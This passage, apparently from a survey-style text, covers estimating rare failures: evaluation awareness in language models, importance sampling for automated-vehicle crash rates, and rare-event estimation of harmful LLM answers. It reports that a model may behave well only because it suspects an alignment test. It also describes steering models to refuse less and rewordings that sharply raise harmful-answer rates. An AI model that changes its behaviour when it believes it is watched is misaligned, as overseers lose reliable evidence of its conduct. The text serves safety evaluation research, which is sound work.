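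### When the model recognises the test

A language model may infer from unrealistic details that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5.2. They compared traditional evaluations with real ChatGPT conversations:

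| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning deals with how others oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The range in the second row covers only alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating on tasks. No such remarks appeared in the ability tests.

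The detector, another copy of GPT-5.2, mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The detector read the whole transcript and had to answer a direct question about it, so its results show how recognisable the tests are, not how often the tested model thought about being tested. The other two measures come closer to showing how often it did, but they miss anything the model doesn't write in its reasoning.

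Recognising a test doesn't always affect the result. A model that recognises a maths question as part of an exam still has to solve it. Recognition matters more in alignment tests, where a model could behave well only because it suspects a test. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments.

Deployment simulation avoids most of the clues by having the new model write the next reply in real past conversations. All three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. OpenAI uses the method to forecast failure rates, but realistic conversations alone don't make such forecasts accurate.

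Real conversations are not enough when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one session, and its new actions can differ from those in the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model make up the tools' responses, and gives it four aids:

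- The original session, so that identical actions can get identical results, including connection failures
- The code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands
- A searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- Read-only access to network services

Williams and colleagues tested this on sessions from OpenAI employees. They gave a model based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

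This is strong evidence that the aids help, but a better detector might still find a difference, as the discriminator did in conversations that fooled people. The aids also depend on private code and records, which outside testers usually don't have.

### The cost of filtering

Realism filters can discard failures that a determined attacker would use. A fluency filter removes a jumbled string because ordinary users don't write such things, but an attacker can copy it into a chat window. Simulations of ordinary use can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues therefore still consider adversarial tests essential for rare and severe failures.

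Without filters, however, engineers may have to spend time examining many failures that they can do nothing about, like the 25 pedestrian-caused failures that Corso and colleagues found. Even with simulated drivers that had learned to avoid crashes, there was no known way to avoid about a third of the collisions in the busiest of Nishiyama and colleagues' experiments. A developer who responds to such a failure by making the car brake more readily may cause other crashes.

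Each argument is right about some of the demands. An attacker makes improbable inputs more likely, so filters based on the habits of ordinary users no longer apply, but the other three demands still do. Someone who wants to cause a crash can drive straight at an automated car, but can't exceed the grip of their tyres. The automated car's software still can't prevent a collision that no driver could avoid. An attacker can send a chatbot any text but usually can't rewrite the developer's instructions, so a failure that depends on altered instructions may be irrelevant for a public chatbot.

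Testers can therefore delete impossible inputs and simulator errors but keep improbable failures in a separate list. Engineers working on everyday reliability can ignore that list, while a security team can start with it.

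## How are driving failures found by search turned into crash rates?

After removing unrealistic failures, testers still have to estimate how often the car would crash. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw scenarios at random from the exposure model, simulate each one and calculate the share that end in a crash. On average this gives the crash probability under the exposure model, but it takes too many runs when crashes are rare.

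### Why plain simulation is too slow

If the crash probability is μ and the tester wants a relative error of ε (one standard deviation), the number of runs is

$$N = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million this way, with a relative error of 10%, takes about 100 million runs. The random variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a tester needs about 100 crashes to get within 10%, and each crash takes a million runs on average. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 100 billion runs for a failure probability of one in a billion.

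Waiting for crashes on real roads takes even longer. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculate from US figures for 2013 that vehicles travelled about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash and 99 million miles per fatal crash. An average driver would take 38 years to drive 530,000 miles and almost 7,000 years to drive 99 million.

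### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by the test probability *q(x)* doesn't change the sum:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*. A tester can therefore draw *n* scenarios from *q*, simulate them and compute

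$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

The ratio *p(x)/q(x)* is the importance weight. If the tests include a scenario a thousand times as often as it occurs in traffic, each crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that another car cuts in ahead of the tested car in one of four ways. Two of them always cause a crash, and together they make up one cut-in in a million. The tester runs 1,000 simulations:

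| Cut-in | Natural probability | Test probability | Weight | Tests | Crashes | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap, similar speeds | 0.009999 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow gap, other car much slower | 0.6 in a million | 0.2 | 3 in a million | 200 | 200 | 0.6 in a million |
| Narrow gap, other car brakes hard | 0.4 in a million | 0.4 | 1 in a million | 400 | 400 | 0.4 in a million |

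The car crashes in 60% of the tests, but weighting the results gives the correct crash rate of one in a million. About 120 tests would be enough for a relative error of 10%, whereas plain simulation would need 100 million.

### What happens when the tests miss a failure

The derivation works only if *q(x)* is above zero wherever a failure can occur. Suppose the tester in the example doesn't think of the much slower car and uses that car's 200 tests on the car that brakes hard. There are still 600 crashes in 1,000 tests, but each crash now has a weight of 0.67 in a million, so the estimate falls to 0.4 in a million, which is 60% too low.

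Testers can't detect the mistake from the results. The standard error, which they calculate from the spread of the weighted results, even improves from 3.5% to 2.6% of the estimate. Testers also commonly check whether the weights of all the tests average 1, but the mistake lowers the expected average only to 0.9999994, far too little to notice.

Testing a dangerous scenario too rarely causes a similar problem. If the much slower car appears in one test in 10,000, each of its crashes has a weight of 0.006. A set of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of not including the car, which makes the estimate about 0.4 in a million. If the car appears once, the estimate is about 6.4 in a million. The estimates average out to the correct value over many sets, but a tester who runs only one set will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

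Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, prove a related result for test libraries, which are stored collections of critical scenarios. They score each scenario by multiplying its frequency in recorded driving by the probability that a stand-in model of the car crashes in it, and they add high-scoring scenarios to the library. If testers draw only from the library, the estimate is unbiased as long as the tested car never fails outside it. Since a real car may differ from the stand-in, they recommend occasionally testing scenarios outside the library as well. This removes the bias, but a rare failure outside the library can still have a very large weight in the estimate.

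### Why an optimiser's failures can't simply be reweighted

To weight a crash, a tester needs to know *q(x)*, the probability that the program would generate that scenario. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't provide this probability, and calculating it is impractical because each generation of scenarios depends on the scores of all the earlier ones.

Adding up the natural probabilities of the crashes doesn't solve this either. When speeds and distances vary continuously, any exact combination has a probability of zero, so the tester would need to know how large a region around each crash also leads to crashes. The optimiser may also have skipped entire regions because their early scores were poor. In a test by Corso and colleagues with a pendulum that could fall to the left or the right, adaptive stress testing concentrated on one side.

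Search results are still useful for designing *q*. A tester can place a bell curve around each crash that the search found, combine these curves with some scenarios from the exposure model, and draw new tests from the combination. The tester then knows the probability of each new test and can calculate its weight. The original crashes influence where the new tests go but don't count toward the estimate. Including the exposure model ensures that no possible failure has a test probability of zero, although it may still take millions of tests to find a rare one.

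### The cross-entropy method

The best possible *q* would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,f(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

Every test would then have a weight of exactly *P*<sub>fail</sub>, and a single test would give the answer. But constructing this distribution requires knowing *P*<sub>fail</sub> already. The cross-entropy method instead chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and searches for the member closest to *q**:

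1. Start with a rough proposal distribution and a loose definition of failure, such as coming within two metres of the other car, so that some runs count as failures.
2. Simulate a batch of scenarios and compute the weights of the failures.
3. Fit a new proposal distribution to the weighted failures.
4. Tighten the definition and repeat until it matches a real crash.

For some families, step 3 is a weighted average. Suppose the search adjusts the average inverse time to collision, which is larger in more dangerous cut-ins. Three simulated crashes have values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 per second, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the total weight. The new average is 0.64 per second. The crash at 0.5 has the largest weight because it would be the most common in real traffic relative to how often the program tested it.

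Zhao and colleagues used the method to test how a simulated car responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it. The car had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, which they modelled on track tests of a 2011 Volvo V60. They estimated how often the car would have a conflict (coming too close to the other vehicle), a crash, or a crash with at least moderate injuries. They ran simulations until the 80% confidence interval extended no more than 20% either side of the estimate.

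| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles in accelerated tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

These ratios exaggerate the benefit of importance sampling, because the ordinary miles include all the driving between cut-ins, at 7.64 miles per cut-in, while the accelerated miles include only the cut-ins. For conflicts, plain simulation of cut-ins took about 5,900 runs and importance sampling took 364, so the sampling method accounts for a factor of about 16. The rest comes from skipping the uneventful driving, which plain simulation can also do.

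Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, used a more flexible proposal distribution made of several pieces. It needed 7,840 runs on average, compared with 12,320 for a simpler one. They calculated that plain simulation would need 55 million, about 7,000 times as many. But finding the flexible distribution took another 24,000 runs. With those included, plain simulation would need about 1,700 times as many.

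Huang and colleagues also found that the search can accidentally exclude part of the range. If a batch happens to contain no crashes in one piece of the distribution, the method sets that piece's probability to zero and never tests it again. They therefore set a minimum probability, such as 1%, for every piece.

These experiments described each cut-in with only three numbers. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested an entire driving system on a simulated motorway, including the neural networks that interpret its surroundings. The researchers estimated the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic, adapting the proposal distribution as the tests progressed, and report that this was 2 to 20 times as fast as plain simulation. The advantage of importance sampling grows as the event becomes rarer, and the two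 tasks were very different, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that their method was worse.

### Proposals that react to the traffic

In a longer scenario, a search might control five disturbances at each of 100 time steps, or 500 numbers in total. A simple curve is unlikely to describe which combinations are dangerous, so researchers train a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the current scene, as in the deep-learning version of adaptive stress testing. For importance sampling, however, the network should produce every kind of crash in its natural proportion, not just one kind.

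The weight of a run is the product of the weights at its time steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the scene and *x<sub>t</sub>* the disturbance at time *t*. The tester doesn't need to know the probabilities inside the simulator or the driving system, because they are the same under *p* and *q* and cancel. But small differences between *p* and *q* compound over a run. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few runs with large weights can therefore determine the whole estimate.

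Corso and colleagues trained such networks on the pendulum. With a single network, their more accurate method found only one direction of fall and underestimated the failure probability by 51% on average. Using two networks, each specialised in a different direction, reduced the average error to 4%. They could measure these errors because the pendulum was simple enough to find the correct probability with five million plain simulations.

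*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) includes a driving test based on the pedestrian crossing of Koren and colleagues, with runs of 100 time steps. The method keeps a set of runs and uses the current network to generate new ones. A new run can replace an old one, with a probability that depends on how natural it is and how close it comes to a crash. The network then trains on the updated set.

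Ten million plain simulations gave a crash probability of 59 in a million. Each method then had 50,000 runs, enough for plain simulation to find about three crashes, and Delecki and colleagues repeated the test ten times:

| Method | Average error, with sign | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | +15% | 28% |
| Cross-entropy | −22% | 22% |
| Earlier learned proposal (Corso and colleagues) | −26% | 41% |
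| New learned proposal | −2% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method's estimates were too low by a similar amount each time, so averaging several repetitions would not have corrected the error. The estimates from plain simulation varied more but should be right on average.

Another way to control the weights is to change the traffic only at critical moments. In 2021, Feng and others developed a "naturalistic and adversarial" environment for motorway driving. Surrounding vehicles follow the exposure model most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous manoeuvre at one of these moments. At every other moment *p* and *q* are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the weight doesn't change. A 2023 version used reinforcement learning to choose the manoeuvres and removed uneventful moments from the training data. The researchers tested a real automated car on closed tracks, with simulated vehicles around it,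 and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as in natural traffic.

### Bounds that allow for unexplored regions

For a commercial driving system, there is usually no known crash rate to compare an estimate with, so a tester can't tell whether a stable estimate has missed a type of crash. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual error estimate can be misleading. In an example with two separate failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimate was about 50% too low, but its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%.

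They propose calculating an upper and a lower bound instead. Their method assumes that if a scenario causes a crash, every more extreme scenario does too, so a car that is safe in one scenario is safe in all milder ones. For example, if the tested car avoids a crash when the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared for two seconds, it should also avoid one when that vehicle brakes at 3 for one second. If braking at 7 for three seconds causes a crash, braking at 8 for four seconds should as well.

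Some scenarios remain undecided, such as braking at 5 for three seconds. The upper bound counts all of these as crashes, while the lower bound includes only scenarios at least as extreme as a known crash. A neural network simplifies the boundary of the crash region, but for the upper bound the region must still contain every possible crash. The method then finds the most probable scenarios in different parts of this region and concentrates its tests around them. The initial simulations can come from any search. If they explore poorly, the bounds are wider but still valid.

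Arief and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds. The car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds, so 15 numbers define a scenario. Plain simulation found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simple cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those of more flexible methods and probably too low. For a car with weak brakes, the researchers report that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, gave a bound with a relative error of around 1%. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

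The guarantee holds only if the assumption behind it does. Arief and colleagues checked the assumption by varying pairs of numbers and seeing where crashes occurred. It looked reasonable for their simple car, whose acceleration follows a fixed formula. But Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could pass a critical test but fail a less critical one. For such a system, the method could count a dangerous scenario as safe, which would make the upper bound too low.

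### Building the exposure model from recorded driving

All these methods estimate the crash probability under the exposure model, so they can't correct errors in the model itself. Zhao and colleagues built theirs from a field study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 cars with cameras recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. They kept the roughly 174,000 in which the car behind was closing in on the one that had changed lanes. To generate a new cut-in, their program:

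1. draws the speed of the vehicle that cuts in from the recorded speeds
2. draws the gap from a curve fitted to the recorded gaps
3. draws the time to collision from another curve, which depends on the speed
4. calculates the speed of the tested car from these values

Steps 2 and 3 treat the gap and the time to collision as independent at a given speed, because the recordings showed little connection between them.

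Almost all of the recorded lane changes are harmless, so a single curve mainly fits these and can describe the few dangerous ones badly, although those matter most for the crash rate. Huang and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves to ordinary and extreme values, and estimated 0.74 crashes per million cut-ins. At this rate, we would expect only about 0.13 crashes in 174,000 recorded cut-ins, so the estimate depends mostly on how the curves continue beyond the bulk of the data.

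The choice of curve may change the estimated crash rate considerably. The mileage that Zhao and colleagues report for plain simulation implies about 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins, nine times the estimate of Huang and colleagues from the same recordings. Differences between the two simulated cars could explain part of this gap, but the gap is far larger than the statistical error in Huang and colleagues' estimate, which had an 80% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78 per million.

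Errors in the exposure model carry over directly to the crash rate. In the made-up example, if the much slower car is really twice as common as the model assumes, the true crash rate is 1.6 in a million instead of one in a million. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. A tester could repeat the calculation with several plausible exposure models. If the tests cover all the relevant scenarios, this only requires recalculating the weights, not running new simulations.

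*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) addresses the lack of rare behaviour in recordings by modelling why drivers behave as they do. Its simulated drivers weigh progress against keeping a safe distance and a safe time to collision. Changing the importance of each goal produces eight types of driver, including one who cuts in fast and close. These types make rare crashes easier to interpret than fitted curves do, but recordings are still needed to determine how common each type is.

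Recordings can also become unrepresentative once automated cars are on the road. The drivers in Ann Arbor cut in front of cars driven by people. If an automated car leaves longer gaps, people may cut in front of it more often, so the exposure model would have to change with the driving system.

### Comparing the estimates with real crashes

The accuracy checks in these experiments mostly compare importance sampling with plain simulation. For example, Zhao and colleagues showed that both give the same conflict rate, and Delecki and colleagues compared their estimates with millions of plain simulations. This confirms that the weighting works, but it doesn't test the exposure model or the simulator, because both methods share them.

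These estimates can in principle be compared with crash records. At one cut-in every 7.64 miles, Huang and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about one crash per 10 million miles, and Zhao and colleagues' to about one per 1.1 million. US drivers have between 240,000 and 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year, or roughly one per 5 to 12 million miles. Huang and colleagues' estimate falls within this range, but that is weak evidence for it because the US figure includes sideswipes and mostly concerns human drivers, while the simulations cover only front-end collisions of one car with automatic braking.

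Researchers can also check the simulated traffic separately. In 2023, Yan and others trained a model of human drivers on recordings from real junctions and reported that it reproduced the rate, types and severity of crashes in real crash data. This is good evidence for an exposure model at those junctions, but it doesn't confirm a crash rate for an automated car in that traffic.

Confirming such a rate would require the automated car's own driving record. At one crash per 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to have 100 crashes, the number needed for a relative error of 10%. Huang and colleagues point out that companies also update their software while the cars accumulate miles, so the latest version has driven only part of the total distance.

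## How often does a language model fail on a fixed prompt?

A simulated crash rate can be no better than its exposure model. A language model's failure probability is the sum of *p(x) e(x)* over all prompts, where *p(x)* is the probability that users send prompt *x* and *e(x)*, the elicitation probability, is the probability that the model fails on it. Only *p(x)* requires an exposure model, so a tester who fixes the prompt is left with *e(x)*, whose randomness comes from the model itself. Engineers have to fit curves to recorded lane changes to learn how likely each one is, but a language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any complete answer.

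### Reweighting answers from an altered model

The simplest way to estimate *e(x)* is to send the same prompt many times and count the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so the difference between the models did not show up with one answer per request. The larger percentages are still crude, because a request that fails once in 10,000 answers counts the same as one that fails half the time.

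Importance sampling, which driving engineers use for rare crashes, can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request with fewer sampled answers. The tester samples answers from an altered model that fails more often, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled.

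Suppose the original model agrees to a request in its first token only 0.1% of the time, while the altered model does so 50% of the time. After that token, both models write with the same probabilities. An answer that begins by agreeing then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 400 of 1,000 answers from the altered model begin by agreeing and are harmful, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008. Plain sampling would need about 830,000 answers to be equally precise.

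Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering, which means changing the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They average these numbers over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. Removing more produces more harmful answers but also moves the altered model further from the original, so the weights vary more.

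Two adjustments limit this variation. The first blends the two models' probabilities for each token. If the original model contributes a share α of the blend, no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α, and every answer the original model could give remains possible. The second uses the altered model only for the beginning of the answer and the original model for the rest, so each token after the switch has a ratio of 1. The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the amount of steering, the blend and the switching point, then applied the same settings to all the requests.

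With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for questions that could lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. A request that fails once in 10,000 answers produces only one failure on average in the plain samples, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found none. The method can produce much smaller estimates, but this experiment can't confirm them.

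### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings contained no tricks and mostly kept the meaning, but often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was 0.13 in a million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

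The smallest of these estimates are doubtful, because the altered model may have missed the most likely way for the original model to fail. The researchers therefore checked the worst rewordings with plain sampling. They took 100 requests, sampled 100 answers to each version, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
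| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This confirms that wording matters a great deal, although the table shows the worst rewording rather than a typical one. Some rewordings also softened the request. One replaced "spy on people" with "monitor individuals", which may make a model more willing to help.

The failure rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the whole topic. If one user in 25 chose the wording that fails 28% of the time and everyone else chose the original, 1.1% of the answers would be harmful, and almost all of those would come from the first wording.

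### Failures as rare as one in a billion

Steering requires examples of the unwanted behaviour or of prompts that provoke it, and tuning the altered model requires some actual failures. A tester may have no examples of a failure that occurs once in a hundred million answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by training a copy of the model towards a related goal that they can measure before any failure occurs.

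Suppose the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A yes-or-no test for this failure can't guide the training because it returns "no" for almost every run. The training can instead use the probability of issuing a delete command as its goal, since the model computes that probability at every step. This goal may also include harmless deletions, which the yes-or-no test later filters out. But it should cover every important route to the failure, because the training might make any route it omits even rarer.

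The training changes the copy's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training, to increase

$$\text{progress towards the related goal} \;-\; \lambda \cdot \text{distance from the original model}$$

The second term is a penalty that measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, summed over the text. Without it, the copy could learn to fail the same way every time, and its samples would miss the other ways the original fails.

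The program adjusts λ during training by checking how evenly the importance weights are spread over each batch of *B* texts:

$$\text{effective share} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{B \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four texts with equal weights give an effective share of 1. If their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 97, the share is 0.27, so the four texts give little more information than one text would. When the share falls below a target, the program raises λ, which pulls the copy back towards the original. Once at least a tenth of the texts contain the event, the program computes the share from those texts alone. After training, the tester freezes the copy, samples new texts from it and reweights them as before.

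To check estimates this small, Yang and colleagues mostly used harmless events, such as a particular token appearing in a story. At every position, the model gives the probability that this token comes next, even if it then generates a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over about a million ordinary texts, gives a precise reference value. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% by counting appearances would take about 100 billion texts.

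They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion, in texts of 10 to 50 tokens. The rarest event had a probability of about one in a billion. The table shows how many texts each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value, all on GPT-2 Small. The last column divides the computing cost of plain sampling by that of the new method, including training:

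| Event | Probability | Texts, plain sampling | Texts, Iterative Unalignment | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 (average of ten events) | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three given words in order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three given words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common words in order, in 10 tokens | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |

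For single tokens with probabilities between 10 and 100 in a billion, the average cost ratio on GPT-2 Small stayed above 800 at every reported text length and accuracy level. For common events, training takes far more computation than it saves, so plain sampling is better.

The gain is also smaller when the words can appear in any order, because the copy has to produce every order often enough. Real failures are probably more like these events than like single tokens, since a model can give a harmful answer in many ways. If training misses one of these ways, the effective share can still look good, because it only reflects texts the copy has produced. Driving engineers have the same problem when their tests leave out one type of crash.

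### Sampling without an altered model

Weighted Ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, avoids large importance weights by sampling every token from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses it to generate many answers in parallel, copying some unfinished answers and dropping others at regular intervals.

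Suppose there are eight unfinished answers, each with a weight of 1/8. Six look like refusals, and two look more likely to become harmful. The program picks four answers at random from each group, allowing repeats, and continues them. Each group keeps its total weight, so the four refusals now have 3/16 each and the four others have 1/16 each. If only one answer ends up harmful and it comes from the second group, the estimated failure rate is 1/16. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average because each group's total weight stays the same.

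Liu and colleagues group answers by the model's internal numbers early in an answer and by the judge's score later. The internal numbers can indicate how an answer will continue before the text does. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. The best version of the method was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the judge's score throughout was 0.4 times as efficient as plain sampling, so poor grouping can be less efficient than no grouping.

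Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run gave a rough estimate at best. By the same calculation, the steering method of Angell and colleagues was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling in this test, while they report 10 to 20 times. Their models and tasks were different, but the result suggests that how much an altered model helps depends heavily on how well it suits the task.

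On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's estimates were closer to the reference values than the steering method's in the three categories of harmful request in the main results. But for the two more common failures, its estimates varied at least as much as plain sampling estimates should with the same number of answers. Its clearest gain over plain sampling was for a failure with a probability of 0.25%.

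Weighted Ensemble sampling also gives a better estimate from old samples if the developer later widens the definition of a failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference probability from 44 to 289 in a million. Using the old samples, their best version of Weighted Ensemble gave an estimate of 285 in a million, while the steering method gave 121. The steering method's altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

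Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also generate all text with the original model, but they revise complete answers. Their program cuts an answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher on the property of interest, the program always keeps it. If the new version scores lower by Δ, the program keeps it with probability $e^{-b\Delta}$ (for answers of equal length) and otherwise returns to the old one. With *b* = 0.5, for example, the program keeps 37% of new versions that score 2 points lower.

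This produces a chain of answers that drifts towards high scores, more strongly when *b* is larger. The researchers run the chain with several values of *b*, then combine the results with ordinary samples to recover the original probabilities. The basic method needs only the texts and their scores, not the model's probabilities.

They asked how often another small story model writes text that is very hard to read. Using about as many tokens as plain sampling, the chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by almost 100%, so these estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest stories repeated a single syllable dozens of times. A developer could use such repetition as a warning sign that takes little compute to detect.

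The chains work less well when a failure is isolated from ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues tested them on five of their single-token events, using slightly more computation than for their own method. The chains gave reasonable estimates for the two most common events. They never produced the token for the other three, which had probabilities below two in a million, so those estimates were zero. Settings chosen for each event might have helped, but chains can pass the usual checks without ever reaching the failure.

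### Access, long runs and judges

Testers who don't work for the developer may not be able to use the most efficient methods. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and Iterative Unalignment requires training a copy. The chains require only a way to continue a partial answer. The same is true of Weighted Ensemble sampling if it groups answers by the judge's score. With any method, testers need to use the product's sampling settings, because changing how randomly the model chooses words changes the probability of every answer.

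Long agent runs are harder because small differences between the two models compound over the tokens, as they do over the time steps of a driving scenario. A difference of 0.1% at each of 10,000 tokens can give a weight of about 22,000. The experiments here tested Iterative Unalignment only on texts of at most 50 tokens, and steering only on single answers without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to conversations, but this requires a model of how the user responds to each answer. Part of the exposure model is then needed again, even with a fixed first prompt.

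Reweighting also can't correct the judge's mistakes. If a model fails once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. People would have to check the flagged answers before trusting an estimate below the judge's error rate. The token events avoid this problem because a program can check them exactly.

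Predicting how often users will see the failure requires knowing how often they send the prompt, even if *e(x)* is known exactly. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of failing would produce about one harmful answer a day if users sent it a million times a day. If they sent it once a day, the average wait for a harmful answer would be more than 2,700 years.

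## Can red-team failures be given a real-world frequency when nobody knows what users will ask?

Testers usually know something about what people will type into a chatbot, even though nobody can write down the probability of every possible input. They may be able to define the inputs exactly, collect a sample of them, or reuse conversations with an earlier model. The less they know, the wider the range of failure rates they have to allow for.

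### When testers define the inputs themselves

Wu and Hilton avoided the uncertainty about inputs by defining their own. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words, with each token drawn independently. They then estimated how often a model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. Their three models had one, two and four layers, far fewer than any commercial chatbot.

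The reference values come from running each model on about 4.3 billion texts of each kind and selecting tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear by chance. The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion event would be expected only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

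One group of methods uses importance sampling, in which a program favours input tokens that raise the model's score for the chosen output. This fails if the program never finds a text that triggers the output. The other group extrapolates from the model's activations just before it picks a token. Its main method splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs yield 4.3 billion artificial sets.

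This recombination assumes that the two parts are independent. Suppose the output occurs only when both parts are unusually large, and each is unusually large in 1% of texts. The method would then estimate a probability of one in 10,000. If the parts are always large together, the true probability is one in 100, and if they are never large together, it is zero.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability *P* with

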